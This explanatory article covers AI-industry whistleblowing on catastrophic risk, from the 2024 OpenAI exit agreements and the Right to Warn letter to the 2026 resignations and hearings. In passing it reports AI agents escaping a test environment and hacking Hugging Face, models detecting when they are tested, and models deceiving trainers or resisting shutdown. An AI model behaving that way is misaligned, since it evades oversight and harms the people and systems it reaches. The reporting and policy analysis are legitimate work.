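# Whistleblowing by AI researchers on catastrophic risk: the 2026 warnings and the rules that govern them

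## What counts as whistleblowing about catastrophic AI risk?

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone able to act on it. In the AI industry, the insiders are mostly researchers and engineers, and the danger that worries them most is largely in the future. Since 2024, current and former staff of the leading companies have said publicly that the systems they build could cause mass death or escape human control. Whether an employer can legally punish them for saying so depends on who they are, what they disclosed and who received it.

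The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the best known. Laws use computing power and revenue to determine which developers they cover. Some parts of SB 53, California's statute on frontier AI, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Gantt explains on the labour-law site OnLabor. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes the kinds of risk that staff warn about: models that could help someone design a biological weapon, models that could scale up cyberattacks on hospitals or reservoirs, and models that deceive their trainers or resist shutdown until nobody can reliably supervise them. These risks are catastrophic, meaning they could cause mass death, mass injury or very large damage. Loss of control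 may also be an existential risk, one of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing its say over the future. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% but says current models pose no such threat, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

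### Whistleblowing and its neighbours

Much of the research on whistleblowing starts from a definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli published in 1985 in *Organizational Dissidence*. They defined it as the disclosure by current or former members of an organisation, to someone who may be able to act, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" for which their employer is responsible. The practice therefore does not have to be illegal. On their account, the whistleblower also lacks the authority to stop the practice and must rely on others to do so.

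The word "illegitimate" is hard to apply to AI. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Near and Miceli call an organisation's conduct legitimate when its members and society accept that it has the authority to act that way. An employee who merely dislikes a legitimate decision and argues for a better one is a dissenter but not a whistleblower. Society has not settled whether it is legitimate for a private company to work towards systems that its own staff think might kill everyone, and Near and Miceli leave the judgement of legitimacy to the person who speaks up. So a researcher who objects to a particular training run would count as a whistleblower if she thinks no private company has any right to start it, but not if she only thinks it unwise.

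Other scholars define whistleblowing differently. Hersh (2002), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, finds no universally agreed definition, although most definitions cover more than illegal conduct. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* argues for including outsiders such as customers and external auditors, who also see wrongdoing. A narrower definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, requires the release of non-public information outside normal channels as an act of moral protest. That definition would exclude many of the statements AI researchers have made, because they disclose nothing secret.

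In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's contracts unlawfully discouraged reports to the agency. This complaint is whistleblowing on almost any of these definitions, because insiders reported alleged lawbreaking by their employer to an agency with the power to act. Several other kinds of statement resemble whistleblowing, and news coverage often treats them all as the same thing.

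A public warning is an insider's statement to the public about danger, and it may reveal no secret and allege no breach of law. One example is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 2026. Its signers wrote that industry and government might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks. The Greek news report insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* lists among them Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, co-founders of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. People that senior fit Near and Miceli's definition badly, since they have at least some authority to change what their companies do. (They pleaded that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone.)

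A leak passes internal information to outsiders without the employer's permission, usually anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that unreleased models at both companies had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Leaking evidence of a concealed danger to a reporter is also whistleblowing, but leaking a launch date is not.

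Resigning is different from whistleblowing. Near and Miceli borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "voice", which is protest from within or about an organisation, and "exit", which is leaving it. Whistleblowing is a form of voice. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers who had been building safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic left in February 2026. Their departures were a form of exit, and a letter that only announces a departure discloses nothing. Many resignation letters also carry a warning, but the writer may still accuse nobody of misconduct. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 saying that AI could kill everyone, also said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

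Finally, a company's own incident report is not whistleblowing, because the staff who write it act with their employer's authority. One example is OpenAI's acknowledgement that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Complaints made inside a company are harder to classify. Near and Miceli count internal auditors as whistleblowers even though reporting wrongdoing is part of their job. They leave open whether complaining to one's own manager differs much from complaining to anyone else, since in 1985 nobody had studied the matter. It is therefore unclear whether a safety tester is a whistleblower if she reports an alarming result to her superiors, then reports it again after her manager tells her to drop it.

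### Who speaks, what they disclose, and to whom

Statutes cover much less than the scholarly definitions. A protected disclosure is one that is unlawful to punish because its maker, content and recipient all meet a statute's conditions. Gantt describes these conditions as three choices for lawmakers: which workers to protect, for which disclosures, and through which channels. The statute doesn't protect even a true disclosure if it fails one of these conditions.

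Whether a disclosure is protected depends partly on who makes it, because a law may cover only employees, or only some of them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the US federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees but nobody in a private AI company. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive is far wider. According to eucrim's summary, *whistleblowing directive published*, it extends to trainees, people who work under a contractor's supervision, former staff and job applicants. The difference matters in AI because consultants and external auditors may know as much about a model's dangers as employees do.

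Some whistleblower statutes protect only reports that someone has broken a law. Others also protect reports of danger, but they differ in how grave or specific the danger has to be.

Wilson and colleagues distinguish reports to the employer, to a government body and to the public, which includes the press. Reports to the public tend to get less protection. California's general whistleblower statute, for instance, protects reports made inside the company or to a government agency, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI. Article 6 of the EU Directive, in the chapter *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection* (2020), requires whistleblowers to have reasonable grounds for believing the information and to report it through an approved route. Public disclosure qualifies only if it meets the conditions in a separate article.

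Whistleblowers seldom stay with one recipient. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases dating from 1978 to 2020 from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation; by the last report, the share was above 80%. A law that protects only internal reports would therefore protect many people at first but not later, when they had given up on their employer and had more to fear from it.

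Whistleblowers fear retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, legal threats or other harm that someone suffers because of a disclosure. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it (the range allows for cases where the facts are unknown). This is a rough guide at best to the risk for an ordinary employee, because the sample is small and consists of famous cases in which the report got through. An anti-retaliation law typically lets victims sue or complain to an agency to seek compensation or their old job back.

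In practice, "because of" is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Milder retaliation is even harder to prove. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who, in an anonymous survey, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

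Most whistleblowing statutes use a standard of reasonable belief, which protects people who turn out to be wrong if their belief was reasonable. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, notes that people who report something in error keep their protection under the EU Directive if the mistake was honest. But the standard excuses only mistakes about the kind of thing the statute covers. A law that protects only reports of illegality would cover an engineer who reasonably but wrongly believes that her company falsified a legally required safety filing, but not one who correctly believes that a lawful release will endanger thousands of people.

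### Dangers that break no law

Most US whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, and this is the central difficulty for anyone who wants to report a catastrophic AI risk. The limit comes from how lawmakers have justified these laws. By default, US employers are largely free to dismiss whom they like and to write confidentiality into their contracts. LawAI explains that the public's interest in enforcing the law justifies interfering with that freedom. Protecting people who report conduct that breaks no law therefore requires a different justification.

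In an example from LawAI, a company's internal tests show that its model gives users who bypass its safeguards extremely effective help in making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. California's general statute, which LawAI considers the most important existing protection for frontier AI staff, would not cover her unless the release violated a law or regulation. Showing that the company had broken its own promises would not necessarily help her either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that the state's governor appointed, notes that releasing a model against the developer's own safety policy may be plainly risky and still violate no existing law.

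Judge-made doctrines fill little of the gap. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states where courts recognise a "public policy" exception to the employer's freedom to dismiss, but courts have required the employee to point to a specific statute that someone violated. The OpenAI employees of 2024 tried securities law, arguing in part that a company misleads its investors if it fails to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues consider this route weak because employees of a company that had made no safety commitments would have had nothing to report, however dangerous its models.

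Wilson and colleagues also wrote, in June 2025, that no US law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. That has since changed in California, where staff can now report breaches of the duties SB 53 imposes. The law also protects certain employees who report a danger that breaks no law, if the potential harm is large enough. A few states already protected workers in general who reported such dangers. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception to the rule that state laws protect only reports of violations, and LawAI adds Illinois, whose statute covers a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. A federal bill with similar wording for AI workers was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

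Some arguments favour protecting only reports of illegal conduct. A court can compare conduct with a statute, but danger is a matter of judgement, and the best-informed people in AI disagree sharply about it. LawAI, which favours protecting reports of danger, warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and could spread dangerous knowledge. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for the federal bill, reply that US law has protected reports of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before protecting employees who speak up.

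Their answer is reasonable but limited, because the federal statute they rely on concerns government employees, and it is unclear how well the phrase fits a forecast about AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the same doubt, noting that the nature and timing of the risks are so hard to determine that a specific danger may be difficult to prove. A test result that shows a model assisting with a weapon seems specific enough, but a conviction that the model after next will escape human control probably isn't, and many of the public warnings describe that kind of danger. The paper also mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. That would cover the forecasts, but it might also cover almost anything revealed by a researcher who already thinks extinction is fairly probable.

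A wider law would still leave the evidence inside private companies. An airline worker can report a hazard to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can investigate, enforce its regulations and impose sanctions. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues note that US agencies have few people with the technical training to judge a frontier model, and understanding a system's risks often takes long familiarity with it. Outsiders have also never used the most capable models; Mills's sources describe unreleased systems far more powerful than anything on sale. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this opacity, and the trade-secret and copyright law that helps maintain it, as a reason to look to whistleblowers.

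The secrecy also affects what insiders say. A researcher who warns in general terms breaks no confidence but gives the public nothing to check. If she discloses the test results, she risks a claim for breach of contract, perhaps even if she takes them only to an official. Another employee in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote believed that using a government channel would have violated their confidentiality agreements. Mills's sources described what the models did in testing but withheld their names, so readers can check neither the sources nor the models.

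## How did AI company staff come to ask for a right to warn?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in May 2023. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected Google. He did not accuse the company of wrongdoing and said it had acted very responsibly. Later that month, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included top executives from three leading AI companies, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

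In 2023, senior people could keep their jobs after saying that AI might wipe out humanity. Criticising how a particular company handled that danger was riskier, as staff leaving OpenAI learned from their exit papers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

By May 2024 OpenAI was losing many of its safety researchers. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI*, listed seven who had left within about six months. Two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. Both left on 14 May, and Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities until they "finally reached a breaking point". On 17 May Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, on the news site Vox, that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it.

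The exit agreement included a non-disclosure provision, common in the technology industry, that barred former OpenAI employees from revealing confidential information. It also included a non-disparagement clause that barred them from criticizing the company for life, even if they relied only on public facts. Acknowledging that the agreement existed also violated it. Piper wrote, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, "which is likely worth millions of dollars".

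Vested equity is the shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned. People who leave a company normally give up only the unvested part, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work its staff had already done. Sayidali and colleagues point out that equity makes up a substantial part of pay at many leading AI companies, so the sums were large. Equity is also hard to sell while the company is private. Staff often have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges and controls, which gives the company more leverage over them.

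The secrecy also kept outsiders from knowing why a departing researcher stayed quiet. The researcher might have had no complaint or might have signed away the right to make one, and those who had signed could not say so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said the money at stake was at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Gantt values the equity at about $1.7 million and Sayidali and colleagues at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, and he did not lose the money. But the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined still applied, so he could criticise OpenAI in general terms but could not reveal the confidential information that might have backed up his criticism.

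Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not take it from people who declined to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision, according to Getahun in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. A second Vox story, based on leaked company documents, made that harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed some of the documents containing the equity provisions. Altman's signature shows that he could have known about the provisions but doesn't prove that he did, since chief executives sign many things they haven't read closely.

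Business Insider reported that the wording had been standard since 2019, and that Kwon told staff his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Some departing employees had seven days to sign, and OpenAI resisted when at least two of them asked for more time. Altman's point that the company never used the provision is a weak defence, because the threat could silence everyone who signed even if OpenAI never carried it out.

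OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. They still had to keep the company's information confidential.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, another member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In an interview that June with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments stealing its secrets. He said he shared the memo with board members after a serious security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning. By his account, the alleged leak was a document about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a human),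 which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI denied this. It said that the concerns he had raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work, including those about security.

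Both sides agree that he raised security concerns inside the company, but they disagree about whether the document was confidential and why OpenAI dismissed him. Outsiders can't settle either question without the document and the company's internal messages. Sworn testimony by another former employee, described below, makes his security concerns more credible but doesn't cover why OpenAI dismissed him. Even if his account is right, a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct probably would not have helped him, because weak security at a private AI company is not itself a crime.

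### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Hinton endorsed the letter, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

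The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Yet their confidentiality agreements let them take their concerns only to the companies that might be ignoring them. Nor, they wrote, did ordinary whistleblower laws help with dangers that broke no law. They therefore asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

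1. **No ban on criticism.** A company would neither make nor enforce an agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and it would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. OpenAI's exit agreement, as Vox had described it, would have broken both halves of this promise.
2. **An anonymous route for concerns.** Current and former staff would be able to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. The signatories wanted the anonymity to be verifiable, presumably so that staff would not have to take their employer's word for it.
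3. **A culture of open criticism.** Staff could also take their concerns to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. **No retaliation for going public as a last resort.** A company would not punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signatories attached conditions to the last and most far-reaching of these. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one existed. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

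The signatories asked for less than a general right to leak, but the limits of their demand are vague. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. Suppose a researcher reports an alarming test result, and the board reviews it and decides to release the model anyway. The board would say that the process had worked, but the researcher might well disagree, and she would be risking her career if she acted on her own judgment. It is also unclear how the protection for trade secrets fits with the permission to reveal confidential information, since a company could claim that its safety test results are both confidential and trade secrets.

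A more basic difficulty is that the letter's signatories argued that companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, then asked those companies to bind themselves voluntarily. A voluntary commitment could still be useful, because a company that breaks one embarrasses itself, and embarrassment had just worked on OpenAI. But an employee who relied on the promise might have no way to enforce it. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, without committing to any of the four principles.

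### The complaint to the SEC

Other OpenAI insiders had meanwhile filed a complaint with the SEC in June 2024, and their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to the agency's chair on 1 July. The letter became public on 13 July through The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*. The Post's reporters had obtained it from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican.

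The complaint concerned OpenAI's contracts rather than its models. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations. According to the complaint, the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers whose information leads to successful enforcement.

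These allegations were easier to act on than a warning about extinction, because the SEC already had a rule against such contracts. Sayidali and colleagues explain that imposing a silencing agreement violates the rule even if the agreement never silences anyone. Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back any equity would therefore not have answered the complaint. Kohn argued in his letter that correcting the contracts afterwards was not enough, and pointed out that the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR even though it had agreed to change its wording. The whistleblowers asked the agency to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, make it tell all past and current staff about the violations and their right to report, and order it to correct its culture of secrecy.

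OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether it had opened an investigation.

In a letter to Altman dated 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of any new versions. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had granted it. The answer could have shown whether OpenAI had ever applied the consent requirement. Finally, he asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced, and set a deadline of 15 August for its response.

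### The Senate hearing

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal heard four witnesses who had worked at or overseen AI companies. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, had signed the Right to Warn letter, and Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google and David Evan Harris at Meta.

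Saunders made the most specific allegation. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told the senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also accused the company of repeatedly putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. Under oath, he confirmed that OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement and that those who refused to sign would lose their equity. OpenAI had no witness there to contest any of this. Asked when AI might become as capable as people, he said there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. That estimate was a personal judgement, whereas an investigator could have checked his account of the access controls.

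Toner, a former OpenAI director, gave the senators an example of a safeguard that had failed. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve the release of OpenAI's models, but Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. She wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that her time at OpenAI had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When the Republican senator Josh Hawley pressed her on what Altman had told OpenAI's board about safety, she agreed to elaborate only as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024).

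The witnesses described what staff needed in practice. Mitchell said she had to teach herself the difference between blowing the whistle and breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and she wanted an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions. Saunders asked for a government contact point with people who could understand technical concerns and act on them. He also wanted legal protection for employees who reported suspected harm to society, as well as suspected lawbreaking. Toner said that without such protection, an employee with a serious concern had to guess whether it was enough of a financial issue for the SEC to cover her. Blumenthal called this a very important point.

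### What had changed by the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, Congress had still not passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced that May, was pending. According to Gantt, the bill covers dangers that break no law, as well as security lapses that could let someone steal a model. Aschenbrenner's memo and much of Saunders's testimony were about such lapses.

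California moved faster. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Gantt notes that the law applies to contracts as well as company policies, so a developer cannot use a non-disclosure agreement to stop a covered employee from making a protected report.

OpenAI had dropped the threat to vested equity and published a policy on raising concerns. It made the most important change, revising its exit agreements, within weeks of the press exposing them and before any regulator or legislator required it. The request to protect people who go public with confidential information was less successful. SB 53 protects reports to certain officials and colleagues, but does not list the public as a recipient.

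## Who warned the public in 2026, and how much weight do the warnings bear?

The staff who warned about AI in 2026 mostly addressed the public. A few resigned and posted their reasons on X, more than a thousand signed an open letter, and three former researchers testified to the New York City Council. They ranged from a researcher who was leaving his company four months into his job to that company's chief executive. They did not all warn about the same thing, and some had seen far more than others.

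### The early resignations

Mrinank Sharma led the Safeguards Research Team at Anthropic until February 2026, when he posted his resignation letter on X. His work there included building defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and writing one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* reproduces much of the letter. "The world is in peril," he wrote, but he blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as AI and bioweapons.

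Sharma's criticism of Anthropic was mild. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, how hard it is to act on one's values under constant pressure to set aside what matters most. He described no incident and, as The Federal's *Who is Mrinank Sharma?* notes, gave no single reason for leaving. He planned to write, perhaps take a degree in poetry, and move back to the United Kingdom. Neither outlet reported a reply from Anthropic. Few people were better placed to judge whether Anthropic's defences against bioterrorism work, but he mentioned them only as work he felt lucky to have done.

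KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* grouped together three OpenAI cases that also made news that month. The complaints may have been justified, but none was a warning of mass death. A researcher quit because she thought advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users. An engineer wrote of feeling "the existential threat that AI is posing", in a post that alluded to job losses. The safety executive whom OpenAI had dismissed in January had opposed the release of AI erotica. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

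Alex Turner resigned in July after more than two years of alignment research at Google DeepMind. He objected to a Pentagon contract that, by his account, set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), before resigning he had rallied more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google said it still opposed using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner answered that those commitments were not binding. Both statements can be true, because a company can hold a policy that its contracts do not enforce.

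### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, staff of the leading AI companies published the year's largest warning, a statement of a few sentences titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

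The statement had 1,134 signers on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta AI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

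The personal comments that some signers added varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do and still found the recent pace shocking. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

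The employers that commented were mostly welcoming. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that OpenAI agreed development might need pacing and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. Sam Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

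This document was much safer to sign than the Right to Warn letter of 2024, because an Anthropic engineer who signed it in July 2026 was publicly agreeing with her chief executive.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's reply

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had worked for three years as a pretraining researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous quantities of data.) He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people.) He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

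His argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be deciding on their own whether to develop such systems. According to Mint, he wanted the companies to coordinate and suggested that even a temporary pause on improving capabilities might be necessary.

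The next day he gave an interview to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reported three facts that both his admirers and his critics have reason to cite:

- He had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any equity vested, so he left with none.
- He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.
- He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

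He had seen models become harder to monitor. He said that models now detect when people are testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. He also said that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

Some of what alarmed Coxon was already public. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Coxon described the report as a moment of shock, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. He resigned within two weeks of the report.

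Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, answered on X the following day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was making an honest effort but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time key staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

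On 10 September an Anthropic spokesperson said the company would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported the statement, along with a broader response from Congress than earlier warnings had drawn. Testing for dangerous capabilities is useful, but it doesn't address Hubinger's point that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system do what people intend. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had also removed an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks.

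Two days after the spokesperson's statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. So within a week Coxon's former employer had conceded much of his case, although it had not agreed to stop on its own.

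### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October the full New York City Council held a hearing on AI and also considered ten bills. Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement in 2024, testified remotely under subpoena (Stan, 2026, *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*). Before the hearing, the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, had said that whistleblowers deserved protection and reward. She invited other current and former staff to come forward, confidentially if they preferred (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

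Coxon told the Council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He also said AI now writes most of the code at the companies and staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, said the companies were bad at detecting misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended) and getting worse. He added that OpenAI had taken days to find out what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. He also said Google had signed the Pentagon contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing the terms he had proposed.

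Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified too. Menin asked each to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, did not know the figure and did not think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, said that getting AI wrong would have real consequences and that the company welcomed "smart regulation", according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. SpaceXAI, Musk's company, did not attend despite a subpoena.

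### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Council also asked Dwyer about three safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed. According to Dugan, in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dwyer had played no part in the decision and did not know whether they had been dismissed for sharing information, but said OpenAI had strong internal policies against retaliation. Three days later the researchers gave their own account in an open letter.

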